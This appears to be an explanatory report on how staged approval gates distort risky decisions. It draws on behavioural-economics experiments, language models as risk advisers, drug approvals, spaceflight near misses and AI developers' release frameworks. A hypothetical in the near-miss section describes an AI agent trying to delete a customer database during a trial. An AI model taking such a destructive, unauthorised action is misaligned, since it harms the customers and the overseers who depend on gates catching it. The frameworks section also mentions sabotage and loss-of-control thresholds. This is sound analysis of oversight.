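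Within each pair, both options contain the same 80% chance, and each letter's remaining 20% is the same in both pairs. Anyone who cancelled the shared part would therefore choose the same letter twice. Most people chose B in the first pair and A in the second, which also contradicts prospect theory. In the second pair, option B merges the shared 80% with another 10%, so the shared part is harder to see. Likewise, a gate may be easy to ignore only when a memo presents it as a separate step.

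The commentary argues more broadly that replicating the 1979 answers doesn't establish prospect theory, because several other theories predict the same answers. Descriptions can change choices even if overweighted certainty isn't the reason.

### Whether people stand by their choices

A person might still want to keep an inconsistent preference. Leonard Savage changed his answers after noticing that they violated independence, and experimenters have since given ordinary participants the same opportunity. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), asked Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, showed them where their choices conflicted with the axioms of expected utility, and let them reconsider. On average, the revised choices fitted almost all the axioms better.

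In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked participants which axioms they wanted their choices to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke an axiom they had endorsed. Many changed the choice to fit the axiom. These revisions are better evidence of a mistake than inconsistency alone, because the participants had accepted the standard themselves. They aren't conclusive, since someone who learns that two answers conflict may feel pressure to change one.

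Even if people revise their answers to be consistent, that also does not show which answer was wrong. A manager who prefers the limited release past the gate but the full release from the start could become consistent by choosing either one both times. A company that wants to correct the inconsistency needs to know which plan its managers would settle on.

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) approached the question by removing the risk. For example, a lottery might pay the contents of one box drawn at random from 100, of which 80 contain $45 and 20 are empty. The riskless version pays the average of all the boxes, which is $36 for certain. If someone values that payment at only $28, the reason can't be a dislike of risk, because there is none, so it must be that the value is hard to work out.

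Oprea's participants misvalued riskless payments in much the same way as lotteries, often to the same degree. They seemed to overweight small probabilities even in the riskless tasks, which involved no probabilities, and people who showed a pattern strongly in one kind of task tended to show it in the other. If distorted weights come from the difficulty of the calculation, certainty may get extra weight partly because a certain payoff needs no calculation. This is an inference from Oprea's results, which concern probability weighting and loss aversion rather than release gates or two-stage games.

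Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues objected in a 2025 comment that most participants had answered at least one comprehension question wrong. Those who answered every question correctly valued the riskless payments much more accurately, but still showed the familiar patterns with lotteries. On this reading, many participants had mistaken the riskless payments for lotteries, so their answers are weak evidence of why people misjudge risk.

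Researchers don't yet agree on how to identify a mistake. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods: looking for specific misconceptions, measuring how confident people are in their choices, and checking whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is clearly a mistake. Oprea's experiment used the third method. The methods gave different answers about which risky choices people could improve and which attitudes to risk one should accept as legitimate. Preferences and errors also occur together. In the 2026 experiment on 20 combinations of probabilities, McGranaghan and colleagues estimated that stable differences between people explained about half of the variation in valuations, and noise explained the rest.

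### What a company or regulator should do about it

If a committee's inconsistency is mostly random error, pushing the committee towards caution or boldness would be a mistake, because its errors go both ways. It would do better to collect several independent judgments. Five managers who each recognise their preferred plan 60% of the time will find it by majority vote 68% of the time, as long as they share a preference and their errors are independent.

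A systematic misunderstanding justifies a more specific correction. If the members believe that the limited release guarantees 30, someone should tell them that it yields nothing when the model fails the gate. This correction helps them achieve what they already want, so the company doesn't have to decide how much risk they should be willing to take. The company can test whether the correction worked by giving them time to reflect and then asking whether they stand by their new choice.

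Overriding a stable preference is harder to justify than correcting a mistake. A manager may understand all the probabilities and still want a guarantee, without having miscalculated anything. But the manager's decision also puts other people's money and safety at risk. Shareholders who own many companies may care more about expected profit than about a guarantee from one of them. Users may want a useful product sooner, while people whom the product could harm may want more testing than either the manager or the shareholders would. A regulator who overrules the manager on behalf of these groups has to argue that their preferences should count and say how much.

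The company can treat a reversal caused only by a memo's wording as an error without such an argument, even if it can't tell which of the two choices to keep. To pick one, it has to decide how much risk it is willing to take and whose losses it will count.

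## Experts, committees and language models

Most participants in these experiments were students who chose alone and for small sums. A release committee consists of specialists who decide together, may have millions at stake, and can ask a language model for advice. Each of these differences could weaken or strengthen the distortion.

### Traders, politicians and the public

Experience with risk seems to weaken the certainty effect without removing it. Haigh and List (2005), in *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, gave traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and a group of students a version of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. *The quantum foundations of utility and value* lists the gambles:

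| Pair | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First | $7 for certain | 75% chance of $7, 20% of $10, 5% of nothing |
| Second | 25% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $10 |

In each pair, both options pay the same amount 75% of the time, $7 in the first pair and nothing in the second. The other 25% of the time, the safer option pays $7 and the riskier one pays $10 four times out of five. Someone who follows the independence axiom therefore makes the same choice in both pairs, but many people take the certain $7 in the first and the chance of $10 in the second. Both the traders and the students sometimes showed this pattern, but the traders did so less often.

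In a third task, a 50% draw decided which of the two pairs would pay. According to *Rethinking Economic Measurement Using Statistical Ensembles*, the traders treated this as a single combined gamble, while the students treated the two pairs as unrelated. Traders may therefore be less prone to the pseudocertainty effect, which comes from ignoring a shared stage, but this inference rests on a later interpretation of the data. The paper also describes the two groups' choices in the simple pairs as nearly identical, which is hard to reconcile with Haigh and List's conclusion.

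Traders make many risky choices and soon see the results. A safety reviewer makes far fewer decisions and may never learn whether a model that failed review was dangerous. Politicians, whose work is closer to a regulator's, also show the Allais pattern less often than students. None of these groups consists of physicians, engineers or safety reviewers, so the findings are only a rough guide to how such specialists would choose.

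Students are more consistent than the general public. In *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior*, 49% of 1,199 Japanese respondents showed the Allais pattern, and 6% switched in the opposite direction. When a representative Dutch panel and a group of Dutch students answered the same Allais questions, inconsistent answers were about 15 percentage points more common in the panel. Better-educated members of the panel were more consistent when the prizes were €5 and €25, but education made no difference when the prizes were an imaginary €1 million and €5 million. A committee's qualifications may therefore do little to make its decisions consistent when they involve sums its members have never handled.

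### Whether groups correct the error

In *Are groups more (or less) consistent than individuals?*, Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999) had pairs of people agree on answers to common ratio problems. The pairs were inconsistent in much the same way as individuals. With one exception, working in a pair didn't make people more consistent when they later answered alone.

Larger groups that vote could do worse than individuals, because majority voting magnifies an error that most members share, even though it cancels errors that differ from member to member. If students like those in the 1981 experiment voted independently in committees of five, the share choosing the $30 option would rise from 74% to about 89% in the two-stage game, but fall from 42% to about 35% when they saw the overall chances. The gap between the two descriptions would grow from 32 percentage points to more than 50.

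Discussion could help if one member can show the others the mistake. If one person in four would notice that the limited release isn't really certain, 76% of five-person committees would include at least one person who notices. A member who says that the limited release has only a 25% chance of earning anything is stating a fact the others can check. The pairs in Bone and colleagues' experiment had less to point out to each other, because people can defend a common ratio preference. Discussion may correct pseudocertainty better than it corrects the common ratio effect, though this is a guess. Somebody still has to bring up the overall chances when the memo leaves them out.

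### Higher stakes

In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) tested whether people take more care when more money is at stake, using 955 students in Kenya. The study used two pairs of options. In one pair, the first option was a certain prize, and the second was an 89% chance of the same prize, a 10% chance of five times as much and a 1% chance of nothing. In the other pair, the first option was an 11% chance of the prize, and the second was a 10% chance of five times as much. The basic prize was either 100 Kenyan shillings, about 80 US cents, or 10,000 shillings, the median participant's monthly income. Students who played for real money made a single choice, so no payment lottery could make the certain prize uncertain.

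| Basic prize | Chose the safer option when it was certain | Chose the safer option when it was an 11% chance | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 shillings, real | 15% | 5% | 10 |
| 10,000 shillings, real | 56% | 32% | 24 |
| 100 shillings, imaginary | 28% | 11% | 17 |
| 10,000 shillings, imaginary | 48% | 17% | 31 |

Inconsistency more than doubled when the real prizes were 100 times larger. Haste can't explain this, because students took longer over the larger prizes, a median of 137 seconds compared with 118 for the smaller ones. The Dutch panel showed a similar pattern, with about half of its members inconsistent when the imaginary prizes were in the millions, compared with a fifth when they were €5 and €25.

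The increase doesn't necessarily mean that large sums make people value certainty more. When the prize was 100 shillings, nearly everyone gambled in both pairs, so choices could differ little between them. At 10,000 shillings the sure prize became attractive enough to compete with the gamble, and people's choices could then depend on whether it was certain. Higher stakes might therefore increase the effect of certainty less in a release decision where the two plans are already close in value.

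These results also seem to conflict with the survey by Blavatskyy and colleagues, in which larger real prizes were associated with fewer common ratio choices. The survey compared experiments that differed in many other ways, whereas Gneezy and colleagues assigned people to large or small prizes at random. Their experiment is better evidence about the effect of stakes, but it tested the Allais pairs rather than the common ratio problem. Participants also kept what they won, while much of what a release committee puts at risk belongs to shareholders, users and bystanders. People may choose differently for others than for themselves.

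### Language models as advisers

Early language models made some human-like errors. GPT-3 showed the certainty effect, according to *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025). In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) found that models responded to risk differently depending on how a scenario was described, and suggested that the models had acquired human biases along with human language.

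Models that reason before they answer now follow expected value more closely than conversational models or people do. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, including a certain 3,500 against an 80% chance of 5,000, and compared their answers with those of a hypothetical chooser who always takes the higher expected value. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For people it was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

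The conversational models didn't match human choices well either. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of only 0.42. Conversational models often changed their answers when the options appeared in a different order or as losses instead of gains. People and the reasoning models were much more consistent.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports similar results for some newer models. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10% when it had the lower. When the gamble and the sure option had equal expected values, most models in the experiment preferred the sure option. Expected utility theory allows this ordinary caution, so the preference doesn't show that the models give certainty extra weight.

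In the original example, a language model that maximises expected value would recommend the full release whether or not it counted the gate, so its answer wouldn't show whether it had computed the overall probabilities. A better test is the case where the company loses 3 on reserved computing capacity if the system under review fails. A language model that counts the gate should then recommend the limited release, while one that ignores it will still recommend the full release. Ge and colleagues used only one-stage gambles, so their results don't show whether reasoning models would pass this test.

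In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether small open models obey the independence axiom, and found that they did so more often when they reasoned first. But the prompts told the models to maximise their money, so the test measured their ability to follow that instruction more than any preference for certainty. In the same experiments, Qwen3-4B normally followed expected value closely, but it almost never gambled when a prompt told it to act afraid.

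A model's advice can also depend on how a committee asks for it. In *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash chose between paired gambles and, in separate sessions, set a selling price for each one. The choices and prices favoured different gambles 48% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 31% at the highest. When they differed, the models usually chose the gamble with the likelier, smaller prize but put a higher price on the other. A model could therefore recommend the limited release when a committee asks which plan is better, but put a higher value on the full release when asked to value each plan.

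A committee might instead want advice that reflects its own attitude to risk. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 people to choose between lotteries and then write instructions for Claude Opus 4.5, which predicted their choices in new lotteries. It got 74% right when given their earlier choices and 71% when given their instructions. Its predictions were worse for people who showed more Allais-type patterns, especially when it had only their instructions. Past decisions may therefore be a better guide than instructions to what a committee wants, but an adviser that learns from them could also learn any distortions they contain.

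### An experiment on release committees

None of these experiments put a two-stage release choice to AI developers or safety reviewers. The simplest design that would do so needs one memo in three versions:

| Version | Text of the memo |
|---|---|
| Already passed | The model has passed its safety review. A limited release will earn $30 million. A full release has an 80% chance of earning $45 million and otherwise earns nothing. |
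| Two stages | The model has a 25% chance of passing its safety review in June. If it fails, nothing ships. If it passes, a limited release will earn $30 million, and a full release has an 80% chance of earning $45 million and otherwise earns nothing. |
| Overall chances | The model has a 25% chance of passing its safety review in June. If it fails, nothing ships. Counting that risk, a limited release has a 25% chance of earning $30 million, and a full release has a 20% chance of earning $45 million. |

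Each participant would read one randomly assigned version and immediately choose a plan. The last two versions describe the same review on the same date, so only the wording could cause a reliable difference between them. The 1981 experiment couldn't establish that wording was the cause. If reviewers who read the two-stage memo chose like those whose model had already passed, and more cautiously than those who saw the overall chances, they would show the pseudocertainty effect. If the last two groups chose alike, the wording would do little harm.

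To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in 1981, the experiment would need about 40 people per version, or about 150 for an effect half that size. Several companies would probably have to take part to supply that many reviewers. The millions could be imaginary. In Kenya, choices for large real prizes were closer to answers about large imaginary prizes than to choices for small real prizes, although people were more cautious with real money than they had predicted.

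A 25% gate is a good place to start, because McGranaghan and colleagues found the common ratio effect only when the shared chance was low. Repeating the experiment with a 75% gate would show whether the problem extends to reviews that most models pass. After choosing alone, participants who had read the same version could meet in groups of five and choose again. Half of the groups could receive a language model's recommendation, based on the same memo, before making their group choice.

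Testing language models would be much cheaper. Each model could answer every version hundreds of times in separate sessions, with the order of the plans swapped in half of them. Adding a $3 million loss on reserved capacity, incurred only if the review fails, would show which models take the review stage into account.

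## Staged approval in medicine, product development and spaceflight

Manufacturers, drug regulators and space agencies used approval gates long before AI developers did, and researchers have studied how their decisions go wrong. None of these studies isolates the pseudocertainty effect, because none compares a two-stage description of a choice with a statement of the overall chances. They measure other distortions, which could add to or offset the effect of pseudocertainty on a release decision.

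### Product launches that nobody stops

Companies commonly develop new products using a system called Stage-Gate. A team does the work in stages, and at the gates between them managers decide whether to continue the project or kill it, according to Stage-Gate, the organisation that promotes the system. *The Practice of Project Management in Product Development* calls this the dominant way to organise such work and says that each gate comes before the company commits more resources. The early stages should therefore be cheap, and managers should be able to drop a bad idea before it becomes expensive.

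Bad ideas often survive anyway, partly because of escalation of commitment, which means continuing a failing project because of what one has already invested in it. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more time or money. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments on past spending and found a large effect, stronger for information technology projects than for others.

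The most famous experiment on escalation has replicated less well. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw had business students choose which division of a company should get extra research money. Students who had picked a division themselves gave it more after it did badly, apparently to justify their first choice. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no such effect among 365 people, who put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. Past spending therefore looks like a better-established cause of escalation than personal responsibility.

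Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, found another cause. They asked 142 MBA students and mid-level managers to act as managers at a valve company. An analyst forecast good profits from a new truck valve that required a $2.5 million investment. Two years after launch, its market share was far below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody could fix. The analyst now expected the valve to earn much less than the company was certain to get by dropping it and selling the equipment. All 20 academic experts who saw the figures from an earlier version of the case chose to drop the product. But of the 130 participants who had initially favoured the launch, 68 kept the valve.

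In the study by Biyalogorsky and colleagues, some participants had made the launch decision for the valve themselves and then managed it. Others had only given their boss an anonymous opinion and had spent the two years on a different project. The first group kept the valve more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how promising each participant still thought the valve was. Early optimism mattered more. Participants who had started with a high opinion of the valve judged its poor market share less harshly, and in general participants gave less weight to whatever had disappointed them.

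A preference for certainty can't explain these choices, because selling the equipment was the sure option and also had the higher expected value. Participants might have seen the sale as a sure loss and gambled to avoid it, as prospect theory predicts. Biyalogorsky and colleagues doubted this explanation, because participants responsible for the launch would then have been more reluctant to sell than equally optimistic participants who weren't responsible. In a release decision, early optimism could offset the appeal of a sure option. It could also affect a new reviewer, who may be as slow to give up on the model after reading an enthusiastic launch memo as the person who wrote it.

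Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied real projects at the former mobile phone maker Sony Ericsson. In the early stages, the business cases were so uncertain that managers found them hard to disprove. Better information came later, but by then people were focused on finishing the project and less interested in updating its business case. When someone did revise a case downwards, the extra attention it drew seemed to make cancellation less likely. Klingebiel and Esser found the same pattern at a second company.

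Two companies are too few to show how common this is, and some of the projects may have deserved to continue. But the same timing problem could easily arise in AI. Early test results may be too ambiguous to justify stopping a model, and by the time clearer results arrive, the company may have announced a launch date.

Gates can also be too strict. *Get fat fast* examines whether Stage-Gate leads companies to drop projects that would have succeeded, particularly when teams underestimate the workload at the start. This error is harder to see because a company seldom learns what a cancelled product would have earned, whereas it knows how much it lost on a product it should have cancelled. Its records will therefore tend to make its gates look too lenient, even if both errors are equally common.

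### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to finish its reviews by set deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Haste of the kind they studied can make a gate less accurate even if everyone understands the odds.

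The researchers corrected their data after the FDA objected to it. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of results:

| Version of the data | Safety problems, approved near a deadline | Safety problems, approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

In the corrected data, a drug counted as having a severe safety problem if it left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 2 to 18 percentage points, so the effect could be large or quite small.

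With so few affected drugs, small errors in the data matter. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the original numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, also objected that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In the corrected data only 28% of the drugs fell into that group, so the two sides may have been counting different things. Carpenter admitted the team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too.

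A more basic problem is that reviewers don't assign drugs to deadlines at random. A drug with worrying test results takes longer to review, so it's more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause trouble later. Deadline approvals could therefore be linked to safety problems even if haste didn't cause them. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found, with more data, that approvals piled up before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this analysis left out obvious confounding variables and still contained clear errors. They reran the regressions with cleaner data and more controls, and disputed the link.

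Comparing approvals by calendar date partly avoids the problem, because the end of a month has little to do with how worrying a drug is. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals in several countries surge at the end of the month, before national holidays and in December. About 20% of approvals come in December, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), compared with the 8% expected if they were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved during these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. This makes haste a more plausible cause than the 2008 data alone could, but it isn't proof, because difficult cases might still accumulate until the end of the year.

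Haste could harm an AI developer too. In the earlier example, the gate missed 20% of dangerous models, and a model that passed had a 2.3% chance of being dangerous. If hurried reviewers miss 40% instead, that chance rises to 4.5%. A committee that relied on the gate's usual record would then underestimate the danger by about half, even if it calculated correctly.

### Selling a drug before the final trial

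The FDA can also set a gate after sales begin. Under accelerated approval, a company may sell a drug for a serious condition based on an early sign that the drug works, such as a shrinking tumour, but it must run a later trial to confirm that patients benefit. If the trial fails, the drug is supposed to come off the market.

Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counted the outcomes of accelerated approvals for all diseases, and *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* did the same for cancer. Both counted each use of a drug separately.

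| Approvals | Total | Full approval | Withdrawn | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All diseases, 1992 to 2024 | 344 | 189 | 45 | 110 |
| Cancer, 1992 to 2022 | 167 | 102 | 31 | 34 |

Of the cases with a decision, 19% ended in withdrawal across all diseases and 23% in cancer. By this measure, someone who treated accelerated approval as proof of benefit would have been wrong about one time in five. The true rate may be higher. In the cancer data, withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years and full approval 3.1, so some of the undecided cases could still end in withdrawal.

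Full approval isn't always proof of benefit either. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites a study of cancer drugs that won accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 because they delayed tumour growth. Of those that later received full approval, a third had not been shown to help patients live longer or better. The paper notes that some trials were poorly suited to detecting longer survival, for instance because patients in the comparison group switched to the new drug when their disease got worse.

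The confirming trials are often late. In 2022 a federal inspector found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished trials were behind their original schedule. A study reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, covered 177 trials for approvals from 2012 to mid-2021 and found that 54% missed their due date. That figure is higher at least partly because it also includes trials that finished late.

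A late trial can be a sign that a drug is less beneficial. Among 102 cancer approvals that eventually became permanent, the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their trials first, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. Delay has other causes too. Once patients can get a drug from their doctor, fewer of them will join a trial in which they might receive something else. A company also has less reason to hurry when the trial could end its sales. Some companies never ran the trial, and *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026) found that 3% of all accelerated approvals were withdrawn for this reason.

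Even a clear trial result may not determine what happens to a drug. Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, received accelerated approval in 2023. In its confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and untreated children by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA still gave it full approval for children who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not, partly because families valued improvements in some secondary measures. After several patients died of acute liver failure, the FDA demanded that the company stop shipping the drug, then allowed treatment to resume for patients who could walk.

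It's hard to say how much of this is distortion. Families facing a fatal disease may reasonably accept weak evidence, and waiting for better evidence can also harm patients. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each on average. But once people are using a product, a failed test no longer stops it automatically, and someone has to withdraw it.

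In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before approval, and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. Companies have formally fought a withdrawal only three times. The two cases before the new law took 11 and 30 months, and the one after it took seven. Three cases are too few to show that the law sped up withdrawals, though the shorter time is encouraging.

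An AI developer could create the same problem by releasing a model on the understanding that a fuller evaluation will follow. If the committee considers the later evaluation a formality, it is treating a conditional approval as final. This resembles pseudocertainty, but the approval figures don't show what anyone at the FDA or the drug companies believed about the odds.

### Near misses in spaceflight

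NASA's space shuttles had lost insulating foam on many flights before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. Because those earlier flights returned safely, the foam loss looked like a maintenance problem. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people draw this kind of conclusion from near-misses.

In the first experiment, students and people who worked for NASA rated the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. An organisation that judges managers this way rewards them for luck.

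In later experiments, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather. Dillon and Tinsley gave all of them data on how often such conditions caused a failure, and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk. Its members seemed less worried by the same probability of failure, and hadn't necessarily calculated a lower one.

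Near misses can also happen at a gate. Suppose that during a trial with a company's staff, an AI agent tries to delete a customer database and fails only because the server happens to be down. The trial ends without harm, and the model passes. The committee should count the attempt as evidence of danger, but the trial record may contain only the pass.

People are right to take some comfort from an ordinary success. Suppose a trial causes serious harm 5% of the time if the model's safeguards are sound and 40% of the time if they are weak, and the team considers both equally likely. The team initially estimates the risk at 22.5%. One harmless trial makes sound safeguards more likely, so the estimate for the next trial should fall to 18.5%.

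Now suppose that 2% of trials with sound safeguards end in a narrow escape, compared with 20% of those with weak ones. After a narrow escape, the estimate should rise to 37%. A team that records the escape as a success will believe that the risk has fallen by four percentage points when it should believe that it has risen by more than 14. These figures are invented, but a team would make the same kind of error whenever narrow escapes are much more common with weak safeguards than with sound ones.

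How people describe a near miss affects their response. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern appeared with hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of experience with such hazards. As with pseudocertainty, changing the description changes the decision, but here the description is of a past event.

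### How AI release differs

AI developers get some feedback much faster than drug companies. An online service can record an agent's attempt to break its rules within seconds, whereas a trial of a cancer drug may take years to show whether patients live longer. Fast feedback makes it easier to correct an optimistic forecast, but only if the developer can see the harm. Someone who uses a model to plan a crime may carry it out months later, with nothing to connect it to the model. Other harms, such as a gradual loss of skill among people who rely on AI, could take years to measure. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times, so the results of a three-year confirmatory trial would often apply to a model that nobody uses any more.

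The FDA can also use more than 30 years of accelerated approvals to estimate how often they fail. AI developers have far fewer past releases to use, and each new model differs from the last in ways that may matter.

Harm is only partly reversible in any of these settings. The valve company could sell its equipment and recover some of its money. A regulator can stop the sale of a drug but can't undo the damage to a patient's liver, and nobody can bring back a lost spacecraft. A developer can switch off an online model, which makes deployment easier to reverse than most product launches, but it can't recall data that an agent has leaked or weights that people have downloaded.

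The groups that bear the harm differ even more. A company that launches a failed valve bears most of the loss itself. A patient who takes a drug under accelerated approval runs a serious risk but also stands to gain, and the FDA restricts this route to serious conditions with few other treatments. Astronauts know that spaceflight is dangerous. An AI release can harm people who never agreed to it and don't use the product, such as hospital patients when an attacker uses a model to help disable the hospital's computers.

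## AI developers' release rules and decisions in 2025 and 2026

AI developers mostly write their own release rules, judge for themselves whether a model has met them, and can rewrite them later. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Two laws now give such rules some force. Developers can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by following a code of practice that requires a safety framework. California makes large developers publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. It is harder to catch a company breaking a vague rule, so the fines could discourage companies from writing precise ones.

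### Thresholds and safeguards

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets the European and Californian requirements. It counts a harm as severe if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It sorts models into three tiers for hacking, weapons and loss of control. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is in the second tier if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon, and in the third if it could help an expert develop a highly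 dangerous new one. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless further safeguards reduce it.

Two of OpenAI's practices make it harder to read too much into a reassuring test result. The company treats any one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, so ambiguous results led to more safeguards. But OpenAI makes the final determination by "holistic judgment", so outsiders can't predict its decision from test scores alone.

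Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in its version 3.4, which took effect in July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2. It has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- having enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
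- automating research, particularly research on AI itself

For each threshold, Anthropic's policy sets out what the company plans to do and, separately, the more demanding measures it thinks the whole industry should take. If a model could replace weapons experts, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise governments about the most worrying routes to a weapon. For the industry, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet the industry standard on its own.

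Anthropic reviews its risks on a schedule that is only loosely tied to releases. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, which its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must approve. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. If only its staff are using a model, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Employees may therefore use such a model for weeks before outsiders can read about its risks.

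Anthropic's research threshold is difficult to define because it covers something that hasn't happened before. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. If a normal year makes training nine times more effective, a year at twice the rate makes it 81 times more effective, because it contains two years of progress. In July Anthropic clarified that a steady rate would not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI's help.

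According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told the US financial regulator on November 10 that it had met this threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But some of the policy's strictest duties apply to a model that crosses the threshold, and it isn't clear how they apply when the company has crossed it based on a forecast.

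Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the February 2025 version, if a model reached one of these levels, Google would make it generally available only after a corporate governance body found the safety case adequate. The company revised the framework in September 2025 and added a level for harmful manipulation.

### When a competitor goes first

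All three companies have at some point reserved the option to respond to what competitors do. OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

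Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each capability level to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them, whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers saw the change as a broken promise, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth much.

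Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it must wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic must wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Most realistic situations probably fall between these two, with several developers close together and at least one of them careless. In those cases, the policy allows Anthropic to go ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models already impose much of the risk. If that reasoning plays a major role, the executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must all approve the risk report.

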